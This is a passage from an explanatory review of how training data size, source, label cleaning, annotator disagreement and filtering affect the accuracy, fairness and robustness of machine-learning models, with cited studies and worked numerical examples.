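Training on more data did little to reduce stereotypes. When the largest Google model had to choose between "male" and "female" for a random ImageNet picture, it chose "male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its associations between gender and jobs, such as secretary and manager, did not weaken either. Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset reduced differences in accuracy between groups, but it did so mainly between world regions. The gap between income levels shrank by 0.9 points in two of the three model sizes and grew by 0.6 points in the other.

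The experiment's design explains much of this. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so men appeared beside the word "manager" at about the same rate in all three. A sample ten times larger gives a more precise estimate of that rate but doesn't change it, just as Meng's ρ does not shrink when a survey gets more answers.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models take such patterns from their data. The researchers used software to label the apparent gender and race of people in almost 200 million image regions from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with text. They counted how often words appeared with men or women, and a straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The data also linked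 people who looked Black or Middle Eastern with crime more often than expected. Appearance is an uncertain guide to race, and two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

Web datasets usually grow less tidily than Google's because their makers add new pages and change the filters, so the associations in them can shift. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on a successor of 2 billion pairs. They had each model assign 597 standardised portraits one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and several animals.

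With the larger dataset, models became less likely to choose an animal label. In the larger models, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models it fell by 20% and 47%, though one of them had started by labelling over 99% of the Black men as criminals. An earlier test, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), found that the share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% with the smaller dataset to 41.3% with the larger.

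These percentages show that a larger dataset can make a racist association stronger. They do not measure how often a model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use, because seven of the eight labels were insulting.

A broader comparison suggests that bias depends on which dataset a model is trained on, rather than on the dataset's size. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether each model associated words or pictures of one group, such as young people, more closely with pleasant things than those of another, such as old people. The choice of dataset had a significant effect on these biases, but the number of training examples and the model's size and design did not. Models trained on heavily filtered data tended to be more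 biased, and the strongest effect came from a dataset that a neural network had filtered. The least biased models included those trained on a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person", which Ghate and colleagues thought might be part of the reason.

Dataset size may still affect which biases a model picks up. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared the snap judgements that people and models make from faces. The larger a model's dataset, the more closely the pattern of its judgements resembled that of humans, including subtler prejudices, which a model apparently needs many examples to learn.

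### When another source is worth adding

A simple calculation shows how good a match a new source has to be. Suppose a hospital has n records of its own and wants to estimate its death rate. It can borrow m records from a hospital whose true rate differs by Δ. If outcomes vary about equally at both, pooling the records gives a smaller expected squared error than using its own alone when

Δ² < σ² × (1/n + 1/m).

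With a death rate of about 8% and 1,000 records from each hospital, borrowing the other hospital's records helps if the true rates differ by less than 1.2 percentage points. With unlimited borrowed records, the limit falls to 0.9 points, because the other hospital's patients then far outnumber the hospital's own. But for a group with only 50 patients at each hospital, borrowing helps if the rates differ by up to 5.4 points. The same source can therefore be good for a small group and bad for the hospital as a whole, or the reverse if the small group differs most between hospitals.

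Like Meng's formula, this is exact only for averages, but the experiments show a similar pattern. More data helped most where examples were scarce and the new ones were of the right kind, as with Telugu captions. It made little difference on ImageNet, where the models had already seen plenty of similar pictures. In Alloula and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, the share of older patients in the training data hardly mattered for results on that group. Adding patient data from elsewhere did harm when those patients were too unlike the hospital's own, and adding web pages could strengthen a stereotype when they contained more of it. Alloula and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Hulkund and colleagues, in which models trained on part of a dataset did better in a particular setting than models trained on all of it.

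A developer can include a source but give its records less weight. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests, so a hospital could count each borrowed record as less than one of its own. It could choose the weight by testing several values on patients kept out of training, provided that it checks the results for each group and has enough patients in each to tell a real drop in performance from chance.

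## Whether accuracy, fairness and robustness call for the same data

Wrong labels can make a model less accurate, less fair and less reliable, so correcting them may serve all three aims. But software that looks for errors can wrongly flag data about unusual people, and people disagree about the right label for some examples.

### Cleaning that removes the wrong examples

Automatic label cleaning usually relies on a model's predicted probabilities. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes a widely used method that trains a model, then sets a threshold for each label equal to the average probability the model gives that label among the examples that carry it. The method flags an example as probably mislabelled if the model gives some other label a probability above that label's threshold. Suppose the threshold for "default" is 80%. If a borrower is recorded as having repaid but the model predicts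 an 85% chance of default, the method flags the record.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that models tend to be less confident about people from under-represented groups even when their labels are correct. If most of a group's recorded outcomes are unfavourable, a favourable one looks like an error, though a borrower recorded as having repaid may well have done so.

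Suppose a dataset has 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, with 5% of the labels wrong in each. A filter catches 80% of the wrong labels in both groups. It also rejects 4% of A's correct labels and 24% of B's, the same as the model's error rates in the running example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples before cleaning | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong labels removed | 36 | 4 |
| Correct labels removed | 34 | 23 |
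| Examples left | 830 | 73 |

Label accuracy rises from 95% to almost 99%, but group B loses 27% of its examples while group A loses less than 8%. Of the 27 people removed from B, 23 had correct labels. To address this, Zhang and colleagues train a separate model on each group, use both to evaluate the whole dataset, and limit how far very confident predictions can raise the thresholds.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested, on pictures of skin lesions with some labels corrupted, a method that keeps only the examples with the lowest loss. Early in training, the method discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and the model's accuracy on those classes was zero.

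Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues found more mixed results in a large study of cleaning and fairness, *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, first published in 2023 and extended in 2024. They used five datasets on income, credit and heart disease, and trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, error type, cleaning technique and model type, 26,400 in all. They then compared the results with and without cleaning. They measured fairness by the equal-opportunity gap and by predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be right equally often in each group. The table shows how often cleaning made a statistically significant difference for groups defined by sex, race or age alone.

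| What they cleaned | Accuracy: better / worse | Equal opportunity: better / worse | Predictive parity: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 44% / 13% | 15% / 37% | 31% / 22% |
| Outliers | 22% / 48% | 4% / 49% | 15% / 24% |
| Suspected label errors | 62% / 24% | 81% / 5% | 33% / 48% |

Filling in missing values usually improved accuracy or left it unchanged, but it worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. Repairing labels mostly improved equal opportunity, the opposite of what the worked count would suggest. One reason may be that Guha and colleagues flipped suspect labels instead of dropping the examples. In most cases the software also flagged a larger share of the privileged group than of the other group. The row for labels covers only 21 combinations, and the researchers could not tell how many of the flagged labels were wrong because nobody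 knows the true labels in these datasets. They suspect that current software mainly finds the kinds of error that affect the majority.

A careful choice of technique avoided most of the harm. Guha and colleagues counted 40 cases, each combining a dataset and group, a type of error and a fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one technique did not worsen fairness, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. No technique was always safe. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues later ran 29,736 experiments on missing values alone and found no single best way to fill them in.

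Developers also prune correct data that seem redundant, to save computing. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) found that one of the best pruning methods for average accuracy achieved that accuracy by sacrificing the hardest classes. When it cut a dataset of 100 classes of pictures to a tenth of its size, it removed some classes entirely.

They explain the problem with an easy class and a hard class of equal size, which a model separates with a single cut-off. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one, or about 8.5% overall. If the collector keeps twice as many examples of the hard class as of the easy one, the cut-off moves and the model misclassifies 9.1% of each. The worst-class error falls by three points, while the average rises by just over half a point. Light pruning may not cause this problem, since *Beyond neural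 scaling laws* (2022) reported that removing 20% of ImageNet barely changed accuracy on individual classes. Still, *RCAP* (2026) criticizes leading pruning methods for not accounting for worst-group accuracy.

### Labels without one right answer

Cleaning assumes that each example has a correct label, even if nobody knows it. But whether a comment is insulting may depend on who reads it, in which case the comment has no single correct label.

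Suppose 80% of people in group B find a comment insulting, but only 20% of people in group A do, and 90% of the available labellers come from A. A labeller picked at random calls the comment insulting 26% of the time, and two such labellers agree 62% of the time. If the collector instead takes the majority answer from panels of five labellers, two panels agree 80% of the time, so the labels look more reliable. But only 11% of panels call the comment insulting, so the dataset will probably record it as harmless even though most of group B finds it insulting.

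Recruiting equal numbers from each group would not produce a reliable majority label either, because half of all labellers would then call the comment insulting and the majority would depend on chance. The collector has to keep each answer and record who gave it.

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) warn in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that agreement scores measure how consistent labellers are rather than how good the data is, and that a majority vote can eliminate correct answers that only a few people gave. They recommend repeating the labelling at another time or with other people to see whether the results hold.

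Research on toxic language gives the clearest evidence that this matters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each labeller would answer, and asked moderators of online discussions to choose the mix of labellers whose views should count. The moderators' choices changed 14% of the decisions.

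Chatbot developers face the same problem with preference data, in which people say which of several answers they like best. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the PRISM dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples chosen to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted.

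Asking a wider range of people helps little if the answers they choose between are all alike. In work led by Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models of the time. Someone who wants a more traditional answer cannot express that by choosing between two liberal ones. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers, which made it much easier to learn how preferences vary. They used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States.

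Such data show a developer where people disagree, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer must still favour some people's views over others'. Letting users choose between different behaviours would partly avoid this, though perhaps not for safety rules that protect other people.

### Filters that prefer some writers

Developers of language models filter most of their training text automatically, rarely asking anyone about it, and the filters can favour some writers over others. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a public collection of web pages whose creators had removed every page containing a banned word. This filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, but about 6% of those in English associated with white writers.

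A filter trained to recognise good writing can have similar effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. Its scores did not match other ideas of quality, such as whether an article was factual. The newer filters in Google DeepMind's 2025 experiments on web pictures had a similar drawback.

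A filter may still be worth using, because the web contains a lot of spam. If the filter rejects text in some dialects far more often than in others, a collector can set a separate cut-off for each dialect.

### Fairness against robustness

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it is correctly labelled but rare. A developer worried about noise wants to discard high-loss examples, while one worried about small groups wants to give them more weight. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tested methods that find minority examples by looking for a model's mistakes. As the share of wrong labels grew, the methods selected more mislabelled examples from the majority, and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. Loss alone can't distinguish the two kinds of example, so someone has to check the label or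 know the group.

Group records contain errors too. In the running example, suppose a tenth of the people in each group are recorded in the other. The records then show 180 people in group B, of whom 90 belong to A. The measured error rate for group B is 14% instead of 24%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 10, although the model has not changed. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) found that existing fairness methods left larger gaps as the researchers corrupted more of the group records.

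Even random label errors can affect groups unequally. If 20 of 1,000 people in one group have a disease, flipping a tenth of the labels leaves 18 correct diagnoses and 98 false ones. In a group of the same size where 500 people have the disease, it leaves 450 correct diagnoses and 50 false ones.

Label errors are worse when they are concentrated in one group. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 kinds of model on 15 datasets. The best models lost little accuracy when up to 40% of all labels were wrong at random. The researchers then corrupted labels only within one subgroup, for instance by erasing some diagnoses of high blood pressure among poor people. These errors affected about 7% of all labels on average but consistently made the models less fair. Methods designed for robustness did not reliably prevent this. On unemployment data with errors confined to people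 in two overlapping groups, some of these methods widened the fairness gaps.

Another kind of robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. In adversarial training, the developer alters training inputs in this way and teaches the model to get them right. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Sooksatra and Rivas that this training could make a model less fair.

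Researchers have tried to pursue these aims together since at least 2019, when *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* combined removing poisoned examples, removing duplicates and correcting unfairness. The combination gave a better balance than any one step, though not the best score on every measure. On one dataset, correcting unfairness first gave a less fair result than correcting it last, because the other steps changed the data again.

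In *FR-Train*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier against two other networks. One predicts people's group from the classifier's output, and the classifier learns to make this difficult. The other compares the training examples with a small set of trusted ones, so that the system can give suspicious examples less weight. In tests, poisoning the training data hardly reduced accuracy or fairness. But the method needs trusted labels, which the researchers obtained from crowd workers.

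The same team's *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) removes the need for the trusted set. At each step, the method gives priority to examples with a low loss, which are more likely to be correct, but it limits how many can come from each combination of label and group. A large group with easy examples therefore cannot fill the whole selection. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, so the method uses a fast approximation. It matched or beat earlier methods, but it still needs reliable group records.

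In their own study, Rivas and Frank examined how much robustness a developer can keep under a fixed limit on unfairness. They trained models on 45,222 records from the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. The attacks could change six numbers in a record, including age and working hours. The limit, or budget, applied to the gap between men's and women's average predicted probability of high earnings. In the table, it was set at about 12 percentage points. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

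| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, strongest attack | Predicted high earners, men minus women | High earners found, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.0 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.2 points | −2.7 points |
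| Small neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Small neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Small neural network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

The last two columns are for the strongest attack. With the budget, both models kept part of the protection against attacks and halved the gap in predictions, mostly by predicting high earnings for fewer men. But they correctly identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, so reducing one kind of unfairness reversed another. Under the tightest budget, logistic regression almost closed the gap in predictions, but its balanced accuracy under attack fell to 59%, and the share it correctly identified was 20 points higher among high-earning women than among high-earning men.

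These figures are averages of three runs on one old dataset, and the small reversal for logistic regression is within the variation between runs. Rivas and Frank did not test the budget without adversarial training, so their study cannot show whether robustness makes fairness harder to achieve. They also trained all the models on the same records. A smaller share of women than men in this dataset earned more than $50,000, so equal prediction rates would reduce accuracy somewhat, however many similar records a collector added.

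### When the aims agree and when they conflict

Accuracy, fairness and robustness require the same data when the same missing examples cause all the failures. For example, adding photographs of waterbirds on land lowers the worst-group error, makes the model rely less on the background, and prepares it for a different mix of birds and backgrounds. A group's first few hundred examples often lower the average error as well.

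A limited budget can force a choice between kinds of data that would each help. Suppose the lender in the running example expects a fifth of its future applicants to come from a new region, where the model's error rate is 20%. Elsewhere the error rate is 4% for group A and 24% for group B, and the overall rate is 8.8%. The lender can afford to collect 300 records. Collecting them from group B would cut B's error rate to 14% and the overall rate to 8%, leaving the new region with the highest rate, at 20%. If 300 records from the new region would instead halve its error rate, the overall rate would fall to 6.8%, but B's would stay at 24%. The lender must decide which result matters more, much as a user of Slice Tuner must decide how to weigh fairness against total loss. Records from group B applicants in the new region might serve both aims, but the lender would also need records from group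 A there, because otherwise the model could confuse the region with the group.

Other conflicts arise only from how accuracy is measured. On the unemployment data, Jackson and colleagues saw accuracy stay at about 97% while the gaps between groups grew. About 97% of the records had the same label, so a model could have scored that well by predicting that label for everyone.

Wrong test labels can even make a better model look worse. Suppose a tenth of the comments in a test set come from group B, and 30% of those are labelled wrongly because labellers from group A misread them. One model judges 95% of B's comments correctly, and another reproduces 95% of their recorded labels, mistakes included. Both score 95% on group A. If the models' errors are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, the first model scores 68% on B and 92.3% overall, and the second scores 95% on both. A developer would conclude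 that serving group B lowers overall accuracy by nearly three points. With correct labels, the two models' scores would be reversed.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) had a version of this problem. Removing suspect examples from the training data never improved the model's measured performance, partly because the examples that all three detectors flagged were less than 1% of the data, and partly because errors in the test labels hid some of the benefit of cleaning. Guha and colleagues also left their test labels unchanged.

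Before accepting a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, a developer can ask several members of each group to relabel a few hundred of that group's test examples, then rescore the competing models with the new labels.
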